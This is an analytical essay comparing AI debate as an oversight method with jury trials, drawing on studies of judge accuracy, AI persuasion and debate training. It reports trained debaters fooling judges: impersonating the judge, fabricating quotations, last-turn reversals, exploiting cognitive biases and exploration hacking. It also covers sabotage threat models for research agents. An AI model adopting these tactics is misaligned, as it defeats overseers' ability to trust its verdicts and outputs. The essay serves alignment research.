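The developer of an AI debate system can choose judges for their accuracy, which is a clear advantage over a court, where each lawyer wants jurors who favour the client. Carro and colleagues begin their paper with a trial lawyers' maxim, "The case is won or lost in jury selection." Irving and Askell want to find "superjudges", by analogy with the superforecasters identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals for years. Part of their skill was a method that others could learn, and a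 short course in probability improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or two.

Finding superjudges requires debates on questions with known answers, while AI debate is meant for questions without them. If someone who judges physics debates well is no better than average on medicine, a good record in one subject is weak evidence of how well they will judge another. Irving and Askell do not know how far the skill carries over between subjects. Irving and colleagues mention some easier options. Tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predict belief bias, and people score higher on science tests when the instructions ask about knowledge instead of belief.

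### How well people catch liars

People are only slightly better than chance at telling when another person is lying, so lie detection probably doesn't explain how they can judge human advocates. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined 206 research reports covering more than 24,000 people who tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

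Having a human mind in common with the advocates therefore protects judges less than it seems to. Irving and Askell want experimenters to remove the signs that might reveal a human is lying, such as tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time it takes to invent something, because an AI debater would show none of them. Showing judges a finished transcript is one way to do this. Since people use these signs so poorly, removing them may do little harm, and AI debate is not much worse off than a trial in this respect. Juries have to rely on documents, other witnesses and cross-examination to expose a liar, and AI debate can copy some of these checks.

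Human advocates are also limited in how persuasive they can be, and there is now good evidence that AI systems have passed that limit in written conversation.

### Champion debaters against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI system that tried to change their mind, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were chatting with a human or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something other than politics.

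The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international contest, including four world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a £1,000 prize. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than the comparison chat did. The AI systems, all general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.4, moved ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did when the researchers pooled the three studies. The gap was 6.0 points when the debaters were compared only with AI conversations in their own study.

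The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what that system would have written at any point in their old conversations. In a separate condition, the researchers had AI systems roughly match the length and speed of the debaters' messages.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Points behind unrestricted AI in the same study |
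|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

Coaching did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. Restricting the AI systems removed their entire advantage, leaving them as persuasive as the coached debaters. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners hardly noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

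The experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate, because the speaker had no opponent. The proposals were also matters of policy, so a listener who changed their mind had not made a mistake. In a debate, an opponent that reads as fast as the speaker can look for false claims among the 37. If one exposed flaw decides the debate, as Irving and colleagues intend, making many claims becomes risky. But the listeners in this experiment responded to the number of claims, and a judge with the same habit might still do so after the opponent had refuted one.

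The effect also faded, from an average shift of 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. The fading does little to protect a judge in AI debate, who decides straight after the argument.

The result does support limiting how much a debater writes, as Carro and colleagues did by allowing 100 words a turn. But a limit at which these general-purpose models matched champions might not be enough to constrain a model trained on thousands of verdicts, because that model could learn which 55 words work best.

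### Weaknesses that nobody has met

The worst case is an AI system that finds a flaw in human thinking that no human speaker has exploited. Irving and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a strong enough system could talk a person into something dangerous through text alone. They doubt that one short sentence could do it, so they recommend statements short enough that an attack would need several. The opponent would then have time to point out the attempt and win.

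A lawyer may be as puzzled as the jurors when the other side misleads them with a new trick. In self-play, a debater argues against a copy of itself, so the opponent probably knows the trick too and can warn the judge. But the judge still has to believe the warning while the trick is influencing them.

Developers might notice an attack in the results, for example if whichever debater speaks first suddenly starts to win every time. Irving and colleagues point out that this check fails if the first successful attack also frees the system from supervision. They say safety could come from the debaters never trying such an attack, or from debate working well enough to correct a debater that does. If developers have only the first protection, nothing stops the training from going wrong after a single lapse.

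Courts have had centuries to learn from lawyers' tricks, usually after the tricks had succeeded. New tricks could appear much faster in AI debate, which has no comparable record to draw on. But researchers can look for weaknesses in advance by training a debater to mislead volunteers on harmless questions, which would be unethical with the jury in a real trial.

### What happens as debaters improve

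Early evidence suggested that better debaters help judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reports that in debates about stories, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected arguments for persuasiveness, without checking whether they were true.

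The 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues had a similar result. Judges were more accurate after debates between humans, who argued better than GPT-4, than after debates between GPT-4 debaters, but humans were also more misleading as consultants. This comparison covers only two levels of skill, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. Neither experiment tested debaters beyond roughly human ability, so the results show that judges became more accurate as debaters improved up to about that level, but not what happens beyond it.

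Better debaters are also harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues (2022), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that larger models wrote answers whose flaws were harder to find, but that these models were also better at finding flaws. Honest debaters keep pace only if the ability to find flaws grows at least as much as the difficulty of finding them.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured what happens when a system becomes stronger than its supervisor. The study used four games, including debate, and rated the players with Elo, the system used to predict results in chess. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a fixed gap in ratings, but success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. This need not conflict with Khan and colleagues' result, because they strengthened both debaters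 while keeping the story and questions the same. Two stronger debaters can bring out more of the evidence, but a supervisor becomes less able to use what they say as the gap between them and the supervisor widens.

Criticism can help a judge even when the model it supervises is much more capable. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, one judge could solve only 12.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles, while the model it supervised solved 62.5%. Adding a critic still raised the judge's score by 14 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The judge had access to all the information. The critic could point to a place where the answer did not fit the puzzle or, on programming tasks, to an input that broke the program, and the judge could check it. Such tasks favour debate because checking an objection is much easier than finding it.

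Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges' rate of checking also fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined, and they mostly reported that the critic disagreed. The researchers say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

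Those judges treated the critic as a witness. Jurors have to do this because they were not at the scene and must decide whom to believe. Judges in AI debate should not rely on trust in the speaker, because an AI may be more convincing than any person. Developers could look for judges who check the claims, and test for this before training starts. In these experiments, a single criticism also helped about as much as a longer exchange, so the judge need not listen to either side for long.

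### People and models as judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues tested people against a debater that knew far more than they did. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten subjects such as mirror-image molecules, quantum computers and supersonic airliners. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, with three turns each. The study had five experiments with 507 human participants in total, 92 of whom judged an ordinary debate on their own.

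Of the 92 people, 38 picked the true statement before the debate and 53 did afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, a change this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Among the 80 people who heard a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

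The judges improved, but their final accuracy was still poor. If 92 people guessed at random between two statements, they would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The judges started low partly because, by design, about half of them held a false general belief about the subject, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Those judges' accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after hearing both sides. Judges who started with the right general belief rose from 62% to 70%, so belief bias had weakened but was still present.

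Two further results could help developers decide how to use human judges. In the larger group of people who had judged debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident after the debate. Majority votes by groups of three raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, but discussion of the kind juries hold did not raise it further (63% before, 62% after). A developer can therefore count votes without a discussion, which takes less effort than assembling a jury and, on this evidence, is no less accurate.

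Gemma-3-4B, a small open model and one of the weakest model judges, fits the threshold idea best. It was right 72% of the time before reading the debates and 48% afterwards. GPT-5.2 improved, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not and may have got worse, so stronger judges do not always gain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most of the models probably knew many of the answers already and had less to learn than the people did. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate might work best when the judge is neither very close to the debaters in ability nor very far below them. They call this tentative, since they did not vary the gap in ability directly.

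Panels of identical models lowered accuracy in some set-ups. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer after a debate, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. A judge who held the right answer against the other two gave it up more often than a judge who held the wrong one, although this difference may have been due to chance. By contrast, panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five different models improved after discussion. Juries usually have diverse members without anyone arranging it, but if a developer fills a panel with copies of one model, the judges will tend to make the same mistakes.

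The study's results may not hold for stronger debaters. The researchers wrote the statements, and no specialist checked them. The questions were about single facts and involved no long chains of reasoning. The debaters argued for statements they were given and had not been trained to win debates, so a judge who coped with them might not cope with a debater that had learnt how to persuade people.

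### Knowing more and thinking better

Most debate experiments rely on a substitution that Irving and colleagues made in 2018. They wanted to test debaters that think better than the judge, but the systems of the time were mostly weaker than people. So they proposed giving the debaters information that the judge could not see, using an advantage in knowledge to stand in for an advantage in thinking. Experiments that hide pixels or a story from the judge both do this.

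Hiding the story from the judges keeps the feature that makes human trials manageable. The judges in these experiments could have answered the questions themselves if they had read the text, and every argument they heard used ideas they already had. Success in these experiments is therefore evidence that two opposed advocates can reveal a decisive passage, but much weaker evidence that a judge can assess reasoning that the judge could never have produced.

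Carro and colleagues chose their debaters by general ability instead, and list other ways to create a gap, such as giving only the debaters tools or time to reason. They admit that every method is an imperfect stand-in. They also quote Kenton and colleagues' view that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in logic, creativity and knowledge at once, so an experiment should ideally combine several differences. Their questions only partly created such a gap, because a judge with a search engine could have looked up most of the answers.

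The obstacle that existed in 2018 has partly gone, because AI systems now out-argue champions and know far more than a lay judge. A test closer to the real question could work as follows.

1. Choose questions whose answers somebody can verify independently, but which the judges could not answer even with all the material and plenty of time. Long proofs that a computer has checked would qualify.
2. Give the judges everything the debaters have, so that any remaining gap is one of reasoning.
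3. Train the debaters to win before judges like these, so that the dishonest side has looked for their weaknesses, and then hold the final test with people it has never faced.
4. Repeat the test with a series of stronger debaters and the same group of judges. Compare debate each time with a judge who answers alone and with a judge who hears one adviser.
5. Include some questions that turn on a concept the judges have never learnt, and teach it beforehand to half of them.

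If debate's lead over both comparisons grew as the debaters improved, that would be better evidence than any single accuracy figure. If the lead shrank, developers would learn roughly where the judges' limit lies while the debates were still about harmless questions. Teaching the concept to half of the judges would show how much of any failure came from missing ideas, which training might supply, and how much from persuasion, which it might not. Hackenburg and colleagues' set-up could add another comparison, in which two AI persuaders face the same listener on a factual question, once at full speed and once at human length. The test would still miss any weakness that only a debater stronger than the best one available could find.

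## One verdict in a trial and many verdicts in training

A trial verdict settles one case. If it is wrong, it harms the people in that case, and the loser may be able to appeal. In AI debate, a very large number of verdicts together change what the model does later. No single verdict has to be right, which is an advantage over a court. But if the judge keeps making the same mistake, the model learns to cause that mistake. A judge can therefore cope with every debater that researchers have tried and still have a weakness that shows up only in training.

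Mistakes are also harder to correct in training. An appeals court reviews the record of one trial. A developer has to discover that the judge was wrong before retraining the model, and after a million verdicts it is very hard to trace bad behavior back to the scores that produced it.

### How a rare weakness spreads

Suppose that, after hearing both sides, a judge accepts 80% of true answers and 30% of false ones. If the errors are random, a true answer always has the better chance of winning, so the model still learns to give true answers, only more slowly than it would with a perfect judge. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training. They worry about systematic errors, such as those caused by arguments that exploit people's biases or emotions.

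A second judge could have the same two averages. One false argument in 100 claims that the answer follows from a well-known theorem, and names one that sounds right. The judge accepts 95% of these and about 29% of all other false arguments, so it still accepts 30% overall. The two judges would look equally good in a test on 100 false arguments from an untrained model, because there is a 37% chance that the test includes none of the theorem arguments, and otherwise it will probably include only one or two.

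In training they soon diverge. The table is based on the assumption that after each round, a style's share of the false arguments grows in proportion to how often it won.

| Rounds of training | False arguments in the rare style | False arguments the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 4 | 53% | 64% |
| 6 | 92% | 90% |
| 8 | 99% | 94% |

By the sixth round, false answers win more often than true ones, so training on the scores now pushes the model toward false answers. They eventually win 95% of the time. A court could employ the second judge for years with little harm if lawyers used the style in only one bad case out of 100. AI debate looks much weaker than a trial here because training on its verdicts changes how often debaters use the style.

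The opponent is supposed to prevent this. If Bob learns to show that the theorem doesn't apply, the 95% falls and the style loses its advantage. That works only if the judge stops believing the theorem applies once Bob explains the trick.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports AI judges in about the same state as at the end of the table. Between steps 101 and 150 of two training runs, the judge accepted at least 99.9% of the model's complete wrong answers. It also accepted 97% of the wrong answers cut off at the length limit in one run, and 88% in the other.

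Human judges also have weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit in training. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates in which one debater used an argument designed to trigger a cognitive bias, and they sided with that debater in 121 of 196 such trials (62%). None of the grounds they gave for their decisions protected them from this effect. A model rewarded according to those verdicts would learn to use such arguments more often.

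A trick that fools the judge on one question may also work on most others. Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of their mathematics problems, scoring the answers with either an answer key or a judge. Models scored by the answer key did much better on the problems they had trained on than on new ones, and the difference was smaller for models scored by the judge. The researchers suggest that mathematical skill is tied to particular questions, while a judge's errors are similar across questions. If so, a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect how the model answers all of them.

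Using several judges with different weaknesses could help. Suppose three judges err independently and decide by majority vote. One falls for the theorem trick 95% of the time, and the other two each accept 29% of false arguments of any style. The majority then accepts the trick about 48% of the time. If all three are copies of the vulnerable judge and still err independently, the majority accepts it 99% of the time, so adding copies makes the problem worse. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that diverse juries could limit this kind of exploitation. In their experiments, voting helped groups of people, but no way of combining AI judges improved accuracy significantly. Training a model against a panel would also reward any argument that fools two of the three judges.

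### How verdicts change what people do

Court verdicts also influence people who are not in court. Louis Kaplow, who studies law and economics, argues in *The Value of Accuracy in Adjudication* (1994) that accuracy is valuable partly because it affects how people behave. If courts often clear the guilty or punish the innocent, people gain less by obeying the law.

Suppose a factory would save $60,000 by dumping its waste in a river, and a court that finds it liable will order it to pay $100,000. One court holds 70% of polluters and 20% of clean factories liable. Dumping then raises the factory's expected payment by $50,000, from $20,000 to $70,000. This increase is less than the $60,000 saved, so the factory profits from dumping. A more accurate court holds 90% of polluters and 10% of clean factories liable. Dumping now raises the expected payment by $80,000, which is more than the factory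 saves, so it does better to keep the river clean.

The gap between the two rates is what matters for the factory, and the same is true in AI debate. A judge who accepts 80% of true answers and 30% of false ones gives honesty a lead of 50 percentage points. But false answers in the rare style win 95% of the time, which puts honesty 15 points behind.

The factory's owner is only partly like a model in training, because she responds to what she expects a court to do. She may have heard of only a few verdicts, and she cannot dump waste 1,000 times to learn when courts miss it. She may also care about the river or her neighbours. Training changes the model directly after each batch of verdicts, whether or not the model could predict them, and the model can try thousands of arguments on the judge.

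Lawyers do something closer to training when they hire a mock jury. They present their case to people who resemble the likely jurors, ask which points were convincing, and drop or rewrite the rest. But mock trials take time and money, so a lawyer can test only a few versions. The mock jurors also won't decide the real case, and a lawyer who has learned to win over one jury faces different people in the next trial.

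In a training run, the same AI model often judges every debate. This is like letting lawyers rehearse as often as they like before the jurors who will decide their case, with the jurors forgetting each rehearsal. AI debate looks weaker than a trial in this respect, but developers can copy the courts' protection by keeping some judges out of training and testing the debating model before them. If the model wins much more often before its usual judge than before the new ones, it has probably learnt that judge's weaknesses.

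Lawyers can also adapt by choosing a court. When the law allows a case to go to more than one court, the plaintiff's lawyer can pick the one with the friendlier judges or juries. In training, the judge usually stays the same, and the model adapts its arguments to that judge instead. A defendant can sometimes ask to move the case, so a court's known weakness does not always help the side that chose it. A model's opponent in training cannot move the debate to another judge, so the model could keep exploiting a weakness in its judge unless the opponent could expose it.

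### Training against a judge that never changes

The most direct evidence about repeated verdicts comes from a mathematics experiment that Kenton and colleagues published in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed unchanged throughout training. The judge could solve about 67% of problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, by itself. The trained model started slightly below that rate but soon overtook it, so a weaker model was then supervising a stronger one.

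The researchers used an answer key only for measurement, except in one comparison run that trained directly on it. The judge read only Alice's solution in the baseline and also read Bob's criticism in the debate version.

The judge's reliability was measured with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge is always right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the correct answers. Accuracy would have been misleading, because if 75% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts every solution is right 75% of the time without catching any errors.

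Without Bob, the judge's reliability fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. Alice learnt to write passages impersonating the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such passages when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. She also used an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. People in a courtroom would notice if a lawyer slipped a forged note from the judge into a closing speech, but this judge had only the text that Alice gave it.

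With Bob, the judge's reliability stayed stable for much longer, and Alice did not develop the same tricks late in training. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% in the run that trained on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the answer key.

Two extra correct answers in 100 is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues regard the stability as more important. On questions without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a developer who keeps training the baseline model may make it worse without noticing. The researchers pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs and calculated a 99.87% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate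 also took more training steps to reach its peak.

Some simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two of Alice's solutions made Alice exploit the judge faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy, and her accuracy fell quickly after the peak.

In another comparison, the researchers left the judge almost no chance of solving the problems itself by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then mostly bluffed, making up quotations from Alice's solution or claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge easily believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge became more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. She also started writing in capitals and accusing Bob. Allowing a reply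 helped here, as courts assume it does, but neither side argued in a way that a court would want to encourage.

Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers on purpose. Training reversed this, and she reached a similar peak to an Alice with ordinary instructions, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test, since a model that has learnt to deceive over a long period might be harder to change than one that was only told to.

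### A critic who may lie

In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to "a highly motivated defense attorney" who attacks Alice's solution as strongly as he can, whether or not it is correct. They accept that he may lie. After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob's arguments don't matter as long as they make Alice more accurate.

A court could not take this view, because the people in a case have to live with the verdict. A lawyer who wins with a lie does real harm, and the duty of candour forbids it. In training, the developer can throw away both the verdict and the argument behind it. This tolerance is reasonable for a single debate, but Alice and Bob are the same model. Kenton and colleagues fear that a model rewarded for getting round its user's wishes might learn that the ends justify the means. A model rewarded for bluffing as Bob might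 learn something similar, but the experiment did not test this.

The comparison with a defence lawyer also shows that people would do little of the judging. Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to set the scores, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. People would write the rules of debate, check samples of the results and improve the rules. This is more like the work of a legislature and an inspector than a juror's, and nobody would see each case as a juror does.

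### Word limits in training and in court

Bob could also win without lying, by writing at length. In early trials without a length limit, Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and penalized Bob in proportion to how far he exceeded them. All three limits kept the game balanced. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, using bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

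Courts limit length too. The US federal appeals courts normally allow 13,000 words for each side's main brief, and the Supreme Court usually gives each side half an hour to speak. These limits mainly save the judges' time and stop a rich party from overwhelming a poor one with paperwork. They still leave room for a complicated argument, since 13,000 words is more than 80 times what Bob had. Bob's limit corrected the judge's tendency to side with whoever wrote more.

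Both the fault and its remedy make AI debate look weaker than a court. Kenton and colleagues concede that a critic held to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. A lawyer with an unusually difficult point can ask the court for extra pages, but if Bob could ask for more words, he would presumably learn to ask every time. The researchers hope stronger judges or better rules will make such tight limits unnecessary. They think that, with current models, debate training will produce debaters that fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

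### Why the experiments disagree

The first encouraging result from training came two years earlier. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about stories the judge could not read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had first trained on human verdicts, partly because the original had agreed 72% of the time with a consultant, a model that argues without an opponent. The debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured whichever left the judge more confident in that side. The judge became about four percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Accuracy showed no such rise when they trained a consultant to persuade the judge.

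In another condition, the judge read speeches by two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap with debate, so much of debate's benefit came from the judge reading both sides. But accuracy did not rise as the consultants became more skilled.

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with that of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker judge and got a less reassuring result. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learnt to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. In a longer version of the debate, he learnt to call her solution correct at first, then reject it in his last turn, when she could no longer reply.

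Answers could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on how much more often correct solutions win than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones with a fair critic, but 40% and 5% with a dishonest one. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but accepts them 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so Alice still has reason to solve the problem. The training signal stays useful until the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often.

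Kenton and colleagues think that the difficulty of the problems partly explains the difference between the two experiments. Wells and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of its problems, so they limited the length of its reasoning to make room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, more capable models and a limit on what Bob could write. Because the experiments differed in several ways at once, we can't tell from either one which difference mattered most.

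Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, found a cheaper way to vary one thing at a time. In a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. This produced more than 50,000 texts per problem and cost about $500 per problem. The researchers then calculated what would happen if Alice always used the solution the judge scored highest out of two, five or ten. Choosing from more solutions puts more pressure on the judge, as longer training would.

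On programming problems without a critic, Alice won more often as the pressure grew, but her solutions became less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy, and a reply from Alice raised accuracy further. On mathematical proofs in a computer-checked language, the reply lowered accuracy. On all three types of problem, choosing the best of ten criticisms instead of a random one made no detectable difference to accuracy.

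That last finding seems to contradict Kenton and colleagues, who got no benefit in early trials from a critic that did not train along with Alice. Perhaps such a critic is good enough until Alice learns how to get past it. In the study by Gould and colleagues, she could only choose among solutions that she would have written anyway. If one solution in 1,000 uses a trick that fools the judge, there is only about a 5% chance that any of 50 solutions will use it. A training run covers many thousands of solutions, and Alice can use what she learns from one problem on the next. Gould and colleagues point out that their method cannot detect tricks that spread between problems. They also studied only 28 problems.

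Without training any models, Elasky and colleagues measured whether a debate would give a stronger model better scores to learn from. They counted wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider this the better error to reduce, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that faulty reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Criminal courts make the opposite choice because they would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

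| Experiment | Training | Opponent's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes, with assigned sides and a story hidden from the judge | Verdicts about 4 points more accurate as debaters improved |
| Elasky and colleagues | None | Fewer wrong answers accepted in three of five pairings |
| Gould and colleagues | None; they selected the solutions that the judge rated highest | Prevented a loss of accuracy on programming problems |
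| Wells and colleagues | Yes | More accurate answers, but the critic fooled the judge |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes, with limits on the critic's length | More reliable verdicts and a slightly higher peak |

Some of these experiments measure the judge's accuracy and others measure Alice's, and the two can move in opposite directions, as Wells and colleagues found. Even so, the experiments consistently show that hearing a criticism can improve the scores. Their results differ mainly on what happens once the critic has learnt to win.

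All of them are also simpler than the protocols that theorists have designed to counter obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models with one of these protocols, prover-estimator debate. They describe misaligned incentives even though they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### What else a trained debater has to satisfy

A model that wins its training debates honestly may still be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues work out what else a developer would have to show, using the example of a system that does AI research inside the company that built it.

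The developer would have to show that training had explored enough. Training can reinforce only what the model tries, so if a model kept a decisive objection out of every debate, training would never teach it to use that objection. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One of their ideas is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. A lawyer might also leave out a strong argument on purpose, but the client can ask another lawyer to read the file.

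Debaters can stop improving while they still have ability that the debates don't bring out. Kenton and colleagues matched earlier versions of Alice and Bob against later ones and found that Bob stopped improving after about a quarter of the training and Alice after about 40%. Yet when they trained Bob on the answer key, he learnt to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic.

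Buhl and colleagues propose to continue training after release, with debaters still arguing over the model's answers and actions and the developer retraining it at regular intervals. This looks stronger than a trial, because a court that clears a company does not examine everything the company does afterwards. But retraining corrects a model only after it has acted. If the model makes 500 decisions between updates and each could cost the company at most $20, the company can lose no more than $10,000 before the next update. If a single decision could destroy a power station, the correction would come after the damage was done.

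The plan therefore keeps the system where a single error can do little damage. One copy works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and returns a research paper, and the developer then resets everything. Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as it could be, and compare the expected number of errors with the number needed for successful sabotage.

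Suppose the system takes 20,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them, about 20, are bad. If it would take 200 bad actions to falsify the research convincingly, the developer has a wide margin. If one bad action could cause a disaster, the error rate would have to be below about one in two million to keep the chance of disaster under 1%, and no debate experiment has come close to demonstrating that rate. The argument also fails if copies in different runs can coordinate, because their errors could then add up.

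A paper that leaves the data centre gets a stricter check. The developer trains a copy of the model to assess papers, then holds several debates about each paper and uses the paper only if the judge finds it sound every time. If the judge has a random 30% chance of accepting a false paper in each debate, the paper would pass ten debates about six times in a million. But repeating the debate helps little against a systematic weakness. If the judge accepts 95% of false arguments in one style, a false paper written in that style would pass all ten debates about 60% of the time.
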